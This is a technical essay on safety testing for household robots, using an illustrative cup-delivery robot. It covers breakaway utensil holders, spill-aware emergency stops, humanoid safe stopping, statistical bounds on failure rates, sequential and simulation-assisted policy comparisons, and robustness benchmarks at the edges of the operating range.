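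The reported breaking force of 65 newtons therefore comes from a single holder that did not break. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the true breaking force is slightly higher. This holder has to break before the force on the face exceeds 65 newtons, so underestimating its strength is not cautious, as it would be for a part that must not break. Two weaker versions with a deeper slot, of two millimetres, leave more room for error. Their measured strengths were 53.1 and 45.0 newtons, well above the 25 needed for eating. Chang and colleagues offer these for people with lower pain tolerance, but I would start with one of them for everyone.

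### Why one limit is in software and the other in hardware

The dressing threshold is close to the forces of ordinary dressing, and the robot may approach it many times in one trial. When it does, it should usually try a different movement. Software can do this and can use another threshold for a different garment or person. A mechanical part that broke at 5.4 newtons would leave the user half dressed whenever a sleeve caught on an elbow.

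A feeding robot should almost never apply 65 newtons to the face. If it does, its software may already have failed, for instance because a sensor has frozen or the arm has lunged faster than the controller can react. The plastic holder can still break, because it needs no sensor, power or computation to do so. But someone has to replace it after it breaks, and its breaking force can't be adjusted during a meal. Chang and colleagues designed it for sudden impacts from the front, so its response to a slow push or a blow from the side needs separate testing.

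A designer can use both kinds of limit in one robot, setting the software limit well below the hardware one. The cup robot can't copy the spoon holder, because a gripper that breaks off would drop the cup. A clutch that slips inside an arm joint would suit the cup robot better, since it can limit the force while the fingers keep hold. The designer would still have to check that the arm can't swing far enough to spill the water when the clutch slips.

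### Stopping with a full cup

The safest stop for an empty arm is usually the fastest one, but with an open cup in the gripper, a fast stop can throw water over the person it was meant to protect. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) address this in *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots* with software that models the water as a pendulum whose length depends on the width of the cup and the depth of the water. Twenty times a second, the software calculates the fastest stop that keeps the water's surface within a set angle relative to the cup, so an up-to-date plan is always ready when someone triggers the stop.

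In one test, a robot arm carried a cylinder 8 centimetres wide, filled with water to a depth of 10 centimetres. The arm was moving at about 0.5 metres per second when it began to stop. An ordinary stop, which limited jerky motion but ignored the water, took 0.73 seconds. The water's surface tilted by 22.3 degrees and some spilled. A stop that allowed for the water took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees, just over the intended limit of 5 degrees.

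The extra 0.14 seconds also takes up space. If a robot travels at speed v, takes time t_d to detect the hazard and react, and then brakes evenly for time t_b, its stopping distance is:

d = v t_d + ½ v t_b

At 0.5 metres per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the robot travels 15 centimetres before it starts to brake. The ordinary stop then takes another 18 centimetres, for a total of about 33, and the gentler stop takes another 22, for a total of about 37. Faster detection that cut the delay to 0.2 seconds would save 5 centimetres, more than the 4 that the gentler stop adds.

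The real difference may be larger than 4 centimetres, because the arm can't have braked evenly in the ordinary stop. Braking evenly from 0.5 metres per second over 0.73 seconds would tilt the water steadily by only about 4 degrees. A tilt of 22.3 degrees suggests that the arm braked much harder at the start, which would also have shortened its stopping distance. The designer should also include the person's movement in the required clearance, because if a hand is reaching forward at one metre per second, it travels another 14 centimetres during the extra 0.14 seconds.

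Water can tilt further before spilling in the robot's cup than in the cylinder in this test, because the robot's operating range limits how full the cup can be. In the widest cup, the water reaches the rim only when its surface tilts 29 degrees. If the ordinary stop tilted the surface by 22.3 degrees, as it did in the test, an upright cup would not spill, but one already leaning 7 degrees in the wrong direction would. The task tolerance allows a lean of 15 degrees, so the designer has to tighten that tolerance, lower the fill level or use the gentler stop.

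The gentler stop also depends on knowing the cup's width. When Hynninen and Kyrki set the pendulum 50% too long, the real arm braked too hard and the water tilted by 8.1 degrees. Setting it 50% too short gave a tilt of 1.8 degrees and a stop of 0.99 seconds. A robot that is unsure of the cup's width could therefore assume a narrow cup, and so a shorter pendulum, and accept a slower stop. The evidence for this rule is weak, because errors in either direction caused similar problems in their simulations.

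The method assumes that the water is level relative to the cup when the stop begins. This is reasonable if conventional software has planned a slosh-free motion, but a policy trained on demonstrations doesn't guarantee it. If the robot has just turned sharply, the water may already be swinging, and the stopping plan will assume the wrong starting state. The maker could estimate the slosh from the cup's recent accelerations, or test emergency stops at the roughest moments of real deliveries.

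When there isn't enough room for the gentler stop, Tsai and colleagues would have the robot prioritize avoiding the person over limiting the spill. That order is sensible for cold water, and it gives the cup robot a gentle stop for when there is enough clearance and a hard stop for when there isn't. They propose testing this with a padded moving obstacle while varying the load, the floor's grip, the clearance and the time available. The maker would need to run such tests on the complete robot, because Hynninen and Kyrki used a fixed arm, and a rolling base can skid or rock when it brakes.

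### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The traditional emergency stop cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid needs them to stay upright, so stopping it this way can make it fall. A 30-kilogram robot releases about 150 joules if its centre of mass drops by half a metre, while the model behind the speed formula allows the chest to absorb only about 1.6 joules in an impact. That gap is too large to ignore, even though much of the energy would go into the floor and the robot itself, and soft padding helps.

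In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define an emergency stop for a humanoid as a controlled movement to a stable standing position, with the motors on throughout. This stop can still fail, depending on what the robot is doing when someone presses the button. They studied a Unitree G1 humanoid that picked up an object from a cart, carried it across a room and put it down. In simulation, they started the emergency stop at many moments of the task and recorded whether the robot reached the standing position without falling or hitting anything.

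When stops were triggered at moments sampled evenly through the task, about 28% failed. In most of these failures, the robot stayed upright with its feet in place, but its arms struck something nearby as they moved to their resting position. The riskiest phases were picking up and putting down, when a household robot is also likely to be closest to a table and a person.

Sun, Pan and colleagues trained a network to recognise moments like these so that the robot could stop before reaching one. On five new runs with the real robot, the network identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments but also flagged 30% of the safe ones as unsafe. In simulation, a stricter setting caught 99.4% of unsafe moments but wrongly flagged 38% of safe ones. A robot that stopped at each of those false alarms would rarely finish a delivery. On floors with more grip, where the robot could trip as it braked, the network's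 accuracy on unsafe moments fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, which is a concern for homes with rubber mats.

They argue that accuracy above 99% meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2, a safety integrity level comparable to the performance levels used for machinery. This doesn't follow, because accuracy on sampled moments doesn't measure how often the system fails dangerously in use.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains the stopping movement and adds a fallback. If the robot predicts that it can no longer stop on its feet, it switches its joints to resist motion and soften the fall. In simulation, the G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It failed from the other 6,500 or so, and even a softened fall can injure someone sitting underneath.

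A humanoid 168 centimetres tall can hit a person about that far away when it falls, and it has to come closer than that to hand over a cup. For this task, a wheeled base that stays upright without power is safer. The designer then has to show that it won't tip over with the arm fully extended and the heaviest permitted cup in the gripper, including during a hard stop.

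## Setting acceptable failure rates and counting the trials that support them

A robot that brings 20 cups of water a day makes 7,300 deliveries a year. If 99% of them succeed, 73 fail. A household might accept 73 failures in which the robot left the cup on the counter and said so, but not 73 in which it rolled over someone's foot. The maker therefore needs to set a separate maximum rate for each kind of failure and run enough trials to support the claim that the robot stays below it.

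### Sorting failures by severity

The table below sorts the cup robot's failures into four classes, again with illustrative figures.

| Class | Example | Permitted rate per delivery | Events per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | The robot cannot grip the cup, leaves it on the counter and reports this | 1 in 50 | 146 in each home |
| Mess or damage | The cup breaks on an empty floor and the robot alerts someone | 1 in 1,000 | 7 in each home |
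| Minor injury | The base bruises someone's foot | 1 in 10,000 | 7 in every ten homes |
| Serious injury | The arm hits someone's face at full speed | 1 in 100 million | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 homes |

The safety requirements state that some of these events must never happen, but no number of trials can establish a rate of zero, so each test needs a maximum acceptable rate. The maker can derive this from the size of its fleet. If 10,000 robots make 73 million deliveries a year and the maker could not defend more than one serious injury in that time, the limit is 1 in 73 million deliveries. The table uses a stricter limit of 1 in 100 million. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the maker should record who made it.

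The rate for minor injuries looks far too high, and many buyers would reject it. But it is close to the lowest rate a maker could realistically test by running deliveries, as the trial counts below show.

Testers should class an event by the worst result it could plausibly have had. If the robot's arm swings at full speed through the space where a seated person's head would normally be, the event counts as a serious injury, even if the arm misses because the person is leaning back. Otherwise the record depends partly on luck. This rule also gives the maker more events to learn from, because near misses are more common than injuries.

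### What a clean run supports

Suppose the robot succeeds in 20 trials out of 20. A robot that fails one time in ten would get the same result 12% of the time, so the trials can't rule it out. A *confidence bound* is a limit on the true rate that the trials support at a stated level of confidence. For a two-sided 95% interval, the lower bound is the success rate p at which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time:

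p²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.832

Twenty trials without a failure support only the claim that a robot succeeds at least 83.2% of the time. At 20 tasks a day, such a robot could still fail about 1,230 times a year.

For harmful failures, only the upper limit on the failure rate matters, so the calculation can put the whole 5% on one side. If there are no failures in n trials, the bound is the failure rate p at which a clean run would occur 5% of the time:

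(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To support a failure rate of one in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. One failure raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the maker then needs about 47,000 trials. Two failures raise the bound to 6.3/n, and five raise it to 10.5/n.

A robot also needs a true failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If that rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the robot has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, its chance is 74%.

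The same calculation applies to published results. *Physical AI* describes a method, Real-Time EXPO-FT, that raised a robot's successes on four tasks from 50 to 116 out of 120. The observed failure rate is 3.3%, but the upper 95% bound is about 7.5%. A household robot with that record might fail 243 or well over 500 times a year.

Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands with several fingers. Of the 89 papers that reported tests on a real robot, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among the 39 that gave a number for each task or condition, the median was 15 trials and the most common number was 10. Abuelsamen calculates that it takes 93 trials to estimate a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, and 381 to estimate it to within five.

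### Telling two policies apart

When the maker changes the training data or the network, it has to find out whether the new policy is better than the old one. Both measured rates are uncertain, so a comparison takes more trials than a single estimate of similar precision. The usual formula for the number of trials per policy is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

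Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With these constants, the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time and detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. The maker needs about 356 trials per policy, or 712 in all, to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

Matching the trials reduces the number needed to compare two policies. The tester puts the cup, chair and robot in the same places for both policies, so that an unusually hard starting position affects both. By Abuelsamen's formula for matched trials, the comparison takes about 233 pairs, or 466 trials, if the policies get different results from 30% of starting positions. But Abuelsamen notes that published work does not report how often policies differ. If their results were unrelated, they would differ 46% of the time and almost all the saving would disappear.

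### Rates per hour and protective functions

Standards rate safety functions by their dangerous failures per hour, using the performance levels described earlier. If a delivery takes three minutes, 30,000 deliveries take 1,500 hours. With no dangerous failures in that time, the upper bound is 3/1,500, or 0.002 per hour. Level a, the lowest, allows at most 0.0001 per hour, so even this large test gives a bound 20 times too high. Supporting the highest failure rate in level d, one dangerous failure per million hours, would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 3.4 years for a hundred robots running day and night.

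Separate protective functions make the problem manageable, because the policy and the protection must both fail before anyone is hurt. Suppose trials show that the policy tries to move the arm too fast near a person in at most 1 in 1,000 deliveries. A conventional speed limiter, rated at one dangerous failure in a million hours, stops it. The robot checks the limiter every 12 hours, so a fault lasts six hours on average before the robot finds it. The limiter is therefore out of action for about six millionths of the time:

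1/1,000 × 6/1,000,000 = 6 in a billion deliveries

This is about 1 in 170 million, which is within the limit for serious injuries. The maker needed only 3,000 failure-free trials to support the policy's part of the calculation.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A voltage spike that disabled the limiter and made the arm lunge would break that assumption. The self-check must also detect every dangerous fault, and the speed the limiter allows must be low enough to prevent the injury. Other ways of causing serious injury, such as tipping over, need their own protection and a share of the same limit.

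### Stopping early without misleading the tester

A tester who has run 50 trials of each policy and found no clear difference may want to run 20 more and test again. With an ordinary statistical test, this makes a false positive more likely, because each repeat is another chance for random variation to cross the significance threshold. Testing at the 5% level five times, at evenly spaced points during the trials, raises the false positive rate to about 14%.

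A *sequential test* accounts in advance for repeated checks of the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The tester first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable rate of false results. After each pair of trials, the tester applies a precalculated rule to the two running totals of successes to decide whether to declare one policy better or continue. The rule divides the permitted risk of error among all the possible stopping points, so a large difference can end the test early. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. It assumes that the trials are independent and that the conditions come from the same distribution throughout, so a tester can't begin with the easy rooms and move on to the hard ones.

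Pass-or-fail scores also discard information. If two policies both fail to deliver the cup, the pair adds nothing to a pass-or-fail comparison, even if one carried the cup to the table and the other never moved. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use graded scores between 0 and 1. Their method starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it after each pair of trials by:

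1 + ξ (new score − old score)

The method sets the weight ξ, between 0 and 1, using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, this multiplier averages at most 1, and the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop as soon as it reaches 20. With a weight of 0.5, a pair of trials in which the new policy scored 0.75 and the old one scored 0.25 would multiply the evidence by 1.25, and 14 such pairs in a row would be enough to reach 20.

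The method was applied to results from a Toyota Research Institute study that had compared policies on five real tasks, with 50 trials per policy on each. Sequential testing would have reduced the 500 trials to 376 with pass-or-fail scores and to 286 with graded scores, a cut of about 43%. An older sequential method would have needed slightly fewer trials, 260, with the same graded scores. On a task that involved cutting an apple, 29 pairs of graded scores were enough to settle a comparison that 50 pairs of pass-or-fail results had left unsettled.

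A graded score measures average progress through a task rather than how often the robot completes it. If carrying a cup of water halfway earns half credit, a policy that always does so scores higher than one that delivers the cup 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing, but only the second ever delivers the water. The tester should decide before the trials which steps earn credit and how much, and should not include harm in the score.

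### Adding evidence from simulation

Simulated deliveries are cheap, but a simulator may consistently overestimate the robot. SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, uses a small number of real trials to correct this error. For each real trial, the tester builds a matching scene in the simulator and runs the policy there too. The estimate is then:

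average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the matched trials

Suppose the cup robot scores an average of 0.80 over 760 simulated deliveries. In the 60 that are each paired with a real delivery, the real score is 0.10 lower on average, so the estimated real score is 0.70. If the gap is nearly the same in every pair, 60 pairs measure it precisely and the extra simulations narrow the confidence interval. If the gap varies widely, the correction is as uncertain as an estimate from real trials alone.

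Badithela and colleagues used SureSim, which combines real and simulated trials, to test how a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same precision, with a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores. For a different policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. Without π0's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

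The method assumes that the matched scenes and the extra simulated ones cover the same range of conditions. This was only roughly true in these experiments, because the extra objects came from a separate library of 3D models, filtered to resemble the real ones. The maker of the cup robot would also have to model its cups, rooms and chairs, which may cost more than the real trials the method saves.

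Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators without matching individual trials. Their method considers each possible value of the true success rate and bets against it. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each real trial, chooses a stake λ. For a candidate rate m and a result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the trial multiplies the wealth by:

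1 + λ (y − m)

Suppose the candidate success rate is 90% and the stake is −1, a bet that the robot does worse. Each success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.9, and each failure multiplies it by 1.9. If the true rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 1. If the true rate is 70%, the average is 1.2, so the wealth tends to grow. When the wealth reaches 20, the method rules out that candidate. The remaining candidates form the 95% interval, and the tester can stop at any time.

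The simulators help to choose the stakes. Each one predicts the average result and how much results will vary, and after every real trial the method gives more weight to the simulators whose predictions fitted best. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval is still valid. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) proves this by showing that if the candidate rate is the true rate, the gambler's expected wealth stays the same whatever the stake, provided he or she sets it before the trial. The proof assumes that the real trials are independent and come from the same range of conditions.

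In tests on artificial data and three robots, Chen and Weng's intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those from nine comparison methods. The reduction was about 32% with 30 trials or fewer, and 10% with ten or fewer. These figures average over all nine methods, so the gain over the best of them may be smaller.

Neither method can shorten the run of 30,000 clean trials needed for a rate of 1 in 10,000. In the betting method, a bet against a harm rate p multiplies the wealth by at most 1/(1 − p) after each clean trial. The wealth therefore can't reach 20 until (1 − p)ⁿ has fallen to 0.05, which is the equation behind the 3/n rule. SureSim has the same limit because a simulator may never reproduce a hazard that occurs in real homes, and only real trials can reveal that. Simulation can save trials when the maker is estimating an average score, but a low limit on harm still needs real experience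 or separate protection.

### The Toyota Research Institute study

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) shows how much care a trustworthy comparison of robot policies takes. The team trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, trained them further on a particular task, and compared them with policies trained only on that task. The evaluation included 1,800 real trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and conditions, and 200 simulated trials for each combination.

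The team grouped the real trials into bundles. Every policy in a bundle attempted the same starting arrangement of objects once, in random order, so that changing daylight would not consistently favour one policy. The evaluator restored the arrangement between attempts by matching the live camera image to a stored picture. Evaluators did not know which policy was running, so they couldn't be more lenient with the one they expected to win.

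They also answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, including some from earlier rounds. These reviewers disagreed with 2.31% of the original success scores and 6.25% of the yes-or-no answers. The team corrected five trials before calculating its results.

A scoring error of 2% hardly matters when comparing a policy that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 70% of the time, but it is 20 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. For the cup robot, the tester should therefore use scales, a camera above the table and force sensors where possible, and have a second person review every event that might count as harm.

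The team also corrected for multiple comparisons. Three policies allow three pairwise comparisons, each with a chance of a false result. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% among them, so each comparison must meet a threshold of about 1.7%. The team reported making this correction within each task but not across tasks. With 16 simulated tasks, the chance of at least one false result could be as high as 56%. The combined result, that the broadly trained policies did better after further training, is therefore more reliable than any single task's result.

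The evaluation still had limitations despite these precautions. The team evaluated only one trained copy of each policy, so the results don't show how much another training run would differ. After the evaluation, it also found an error in how it had scaled the training data. It deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see. Those rates are useful for comparing training methods, but not for predicting how often a robot would succeed in a home.

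### A test plan for the cup robot

Before testing, the manufacturer freezes the software and defines the success criterion and the severity classes for failures. It samples trial conditions at random from the robot's operating range, tests the extremes of that range separately, and spreads the trials over many homes. It uses an instrumented dummy instead of a person wherever a failure could cause injury.

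If the maker has two versions of the policy, it first chooses between them by running matched trials, grading each one, and comparing the scores with a sequential test. A cup that leaves the counter might score 0.25, one that reaches the side table 0.5, one that stands on the table 0.75, and a delivery that meets every tolerance 1. The maker stops after 233 pairs if the test has not shown a difference.

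The chosen version then goes through one long series of deliveries, and the tester scores each delivery for every class. The last column shows the chance that a robot better than the limit will pass.

| Class | Permitted rate | Deliveries | Result needed to pass | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | 1 in 50 | 1,000 | At most 12 events | 79% if the true rate is 1 in 100 |
| Mess or damage | 1 in 1,000 | 6,300 | At most 2 events | 87% if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 |
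| Minor injury | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | No events | 74% if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious injury | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | No events | Not practical to test this way |

The counts are cumulative, so the first 1,000 deliveries also count toward the 6,300 and the 30,000. A poor robot will usually fail early, before the maker has paid for the longest run. If each delivery takes five minutes including the reset, the first 1,000 take 83 robot-hours, 6,300 take 525 and 30,000 take 2,500. Ten robots working day and night could finish all 30,000 in about ten and a half days, but they would need 285 years for 300 million.

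The maker can reduce the 30,000 trials by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose observations in homes show that someone's foot is in the robot's path in at most 1 in 20 deliveries. The robot can then hit the foot in up to 1 in 500 of those cases and still meet the overall limit of 1 in 10,000. Showing that it does so takes about 1,500 trials with a dummy foot in the way and no hits. The maker also needs good evidence for the 1 in 20 figure, because the injury rate doubles if feet are in the path twice as often. Other causes of minor injury, such as the gripper pinching a finger, need similar tests and count toward the same limit.

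To prevent serious injuries, the maker relies on separate protective functions and uses the trials to find out how often the policy triggers them. If the policy triggers the speed limiter no more than twice in 6,300 deliveries, the result supports the rate of 1 in 1,000 assumed earlier. The maker also has to test the limiter itself, by commanding excessive speeds with the arm in different positions and by disconnecting one of the limiter's sensors to check that the arm stops.

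The plan tests several classes but needs no Bonferroni correction, because the cup robot has to pass every test. If its true failure rate is too high in even one class, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that class's test, and the other tests can only lower its chance of passing overall. The Toyota team, by contrast, could have reported a difference if any one comparison had crossed its threshold, so more comparisons meant more chances of a false result.

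Repeated attempts increase the risk of passing an unsafe policy. If the maker retrains the policy after each failure and restarts the test, each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is about 40%. The maker should therefore report every attempt, start the count from zero each time, and require a longer run of trials without a failure after any failed attempt.

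## Testing at the edges of the operating range

Random trials from across the operating range rarely test its limits. If light and load vary evenly and independently, only about 10 of 1,000 deliveries combine the dimmest tenth of the permitted lighting with the heaviest tenth of the permitted loads. The tester therefore has to deliberately create *edge conditions*, which are conditions at or near the limit of the operating range.

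### Changing one factor at a time

The tester starts with conditions in which the robot usually succeeds, such as a kitchen at 300 lux, and measures the success rate. The tester then lowers the light to 200, 100, 50 and 25 lux, keeping the cup, chair and request the same and running the same number of trials at each level. Testing below the permitted minimum of 100 lux measures the margin between the limit and failure. The tester then returns the light to 300 lux and moves on to the next factor.

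Varying one factor at a time takes relatively few trials and makes it clear which factor caused a failure. Testing twelve factors at five levels each, with 30 trials per level, takes 1,800 deliveries, whereas testing every combination once would take about 244 million.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the simulated LIBERO tasks while varying seven factors. Modest changes to the camera's view or the arm's starting pose cut success from around 95% to below 30%. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on the same tests. The table gives success rates in percent for two models from each study.

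| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | π0 (2025) | π0.5 (2026) | GR00T N1.7 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 96.5 | 97.9 |
| Camera view | 59.7 | 15.8 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 75.1 | 38.4 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 86.5 | 74.9 |
| Wording of the request | 81.5 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 96.8 | 94.9 |
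| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 93.7 |

Changes to camera view and starting pose lowered scores the most in both years. π0.5 is much less sensitive to them than its predecessor π0, and differences between the two teams' set-ups are unlikely to explain all of the rise from 6.6% to 75.1%. But Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 handles a new starting pose about as badly as OpenVLA-OFT did a year earlier. A buyer could not have learned this from the ordinary scores. The six systems that Wang and colleagues tested were within 1.6 percentage points of each other under normal conditions, but 14.6 points apart when averaged over the changes other than wording.

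A model can also pass a one-factor test for the wrong reason. Rewording the request barely reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, so Fei and colleagues removed the request. On one group of tasks, success hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, success fell to nearly zero, and models often still carried out the original task. The model had tolerated new wording largely because it made little use of the words. For the cup robot, the tester should rephrase "bring the cup" and also put two cups on the counter and ask for each in turn.

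Tolerance to lighting also had a hidden cause, the wrist camera, whose close-up view changes less with the room's lighting. Three models could work from that view and still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs with the main camera's image blacked out. If a splash dirtied the cup robot's wrist camera, the robot might lose its tolerance for dim rooms as well.

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 22 changes, each at three strengths. The models' normal success rates of 79% to 97% fell to between 40% and 63% on average under these changes. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success to a third of its normal rate. Noise in the reported hand position cut it to 39% of normal, and motion blur to 46%. Delayed commands did more harm (48% of normal) than dropped ones (70%), so the maker of a cup robot should test with a slow processor as well as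 a faulty connection.

The result for hand position conflicts with the LIBERO-RIG study, in which errors in the reported position made no difference on average. The two tests may have used errors of different sizes, or one may have used errors that changed from moment to moment. Either way, the maker has to test its own policy with the errors its sensors produce.

Testing a change at several strengths shows how suddenly a policy fails. As motion blur increased over three levels, π0.5 kept 67%, then 36%, then 0.5% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three. OpenVLA-OFT failed almost every run with even the mildest distracting text added to the request. If performance declines gradually, the designer can set the limit at an intermediate strength. If it has already collapsed at the mildest level, the tester has to try smaller changes, and the designer may have to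 exclude the condition or retrain the policy.

### Measuring harm under the same change

*MANIGUARD*, from August 2026, counts harm as well as the successes counted in the studies above. It has 200 simulated household tasks, such as taking a dish from a crowded table without toppling anything, or closing a jar before lifting it. For each task, it changes the target's colour, the wording of the request, the position of the objects or the background, one at a time. The safety rule stays the same, so any increase in violations must come from a change in the robot's behaviour.

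After training on these tasks, π0 and π0.5 had almost the same success rate under normal conditions (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke a safety rule in 23.8% of runs and π0.5 in 17.5%. Across the four trained models, 6% to 21% of successful runs included a violation. The most damaging change depended on the model. π0.5 lost the most safe successes when the background or target colour changed, while SmolVLA, a smaller model, lost nearly all of its safe successes when the request was reworded.

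A robot can also appear safe by doing nothing. Models with no training on these tasks avoided violations in 78% to 83% of runs, but in at least half of those runs the arm never touched a relevant object. Of the runs in which it did touch one, 30% to 54% included a violation. The cup robot might spill less in a dark kitchen only because it can't find the cup, so the tester should report spills per cup lifted as well as per request.

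*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, October 2026) makes a similar comparison for robots driving around a kitchen. The test has 625 simulated scenarios and keeps the room, route and obstacle position the same while changing only the obstacle, which may be a baby, a vase or a rubbish bin. A careful robot should pass the baby more slowly and with more clearance than the bin.

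Models that output motions directly often hit the obstacle. Of the runs in which they reached the goal, only 41% to 58% were free of collisions, compared with 95% to 99.5% when a language model instead wrote a short navigation program for a conventional planner. Bae and colleagues also scored whether caution increased from bins to vases to living things, on a scale from −1 to 1. The program-writing systems scored 0.17 to 0.49. The direct models scored below zero, meaning they tended to be less careful near living things, but this result comes from only 6 of the 35 combinations of room and route.

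Asking for caution didn't help. One direct model finished without a collision in 38.7% of runs when the instruction gave only the destination, and in 34.7% when it also named the obstacle and asked the robot to slow down and keep its distance. In one program-writing system, the program set a lower speed within a certain radius of the obstacle, but it also required so much clearance that the robot never came close enough for the lower speed to apply. A reviewer who only read the program would have found a sensible speed limit, so the tester has to measure the speed of the moving robot.

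### Changing several factors together

Two changes that each do little harm can cause failure together. Suppose the cup robot succeeds in 95% of normal deliveries, 85% in dim light and 80% with a clear plastic cup. If each change removes its own share of the successes, independently of the other, the success rate with both is:

95% × (85/95) × (80/95) ≈ 72%

If the tester measures 40% success with both changes, the combination adds a difficulty of its own, perhaps because the robot finds clear cups by their reflections. Fei and colleagues define a measure of this effect that is negative when success with both changes falls below such a prediction.

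Twelve factors, each set to its highest or lowest value, have 4,096 possible combinations. Seven well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pairing of extremes for every two factors, such as dim light with a wide cup and dim light with a narrow one, but they can miss problems that need three factors at once. *Latin hypercube sampling* covers the values between the extremes. It divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are trials and uses each slice once, so 100 trials include 100 different light levels and 100 different loads.

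Some combinations are physically impossible. A cup 6 centimetres wide and 12 centimetres tall, filled to 2.5 centimetres below the rim, holds about 270 millilitres, so the narrowest cup can't carry the largest permitted amount of water. The tester should remove these combinations before scheduling the tests.

*Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) stresses an arm's motors with heat, high current and low voltage separately, then heat with each of the others, then all three. This design is useful because the reader can compare each combination with its parts. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robot maker X Square Robot, varies appearance, task set-up and hardware in simulation. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of runs under conditions like those in its training and in 34.3% under unfamiliar ones.

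A tester can't tell the cause from a drop of that kind alone. When the cup robot fails in a combined test, the tester can return the factors to normal one by one until the robot succeeds again, repeating each step enough times to rule out luck.

### Searching for the failure boundary

The *failure boundary* is the line or surface in the space of operating conditions where the success rate drops below a chosen level. Spreading trials evenly locates it inefficiently, because many trials test conditions where the robot nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In boundary-focused sampling, testers run a first round of trials to find roughly where the success rate changes, then run more trials there.

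*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used this method on simulated arms that pick up an object and put it down. The first round had 20,000 trials, half with the two-fingered Franka Panda arm and half with an arm that uses suction. For the Franka, Latin hypercube sampling spread the trials over eight factors, including the object's friction, mass and size. The software then split the range of each continuous factor into ten parts, kept the parts with success rates between 30% and 70%, and ran 10,000 more Franka trials within them. All 30,000 trials took less than 14 hours on one computer.

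Kim fitted a curve to the Franka's 20,000 trials. With friction coefficient μ and mass m in kilograms, it is:

ln(success rate / failure rate) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

At 50% success, the two rates are equal and the left side is zero. Solving for μ gives the boundary:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 1-kilogram object therefore needs a friction coefficient of about 0.82 for the arm to succeed half the time, and a 0.3-kilogram object needs about 0.49. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the 1-kilogram object, which doesn't match the equation.

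The controller in these trials was scripted, so the line isn't the boundary of any learned policy. Kim also ran seven vision-language-action models on a separate set of 68 scenarios, but all of them failed every scenario, so those results can't be used to map a boundary. Kim works for AgentAI, the company that makes RoboGate, and so has an interest in concluding that robot makers need such a tool, although the paper describes RoboGate as open-source.

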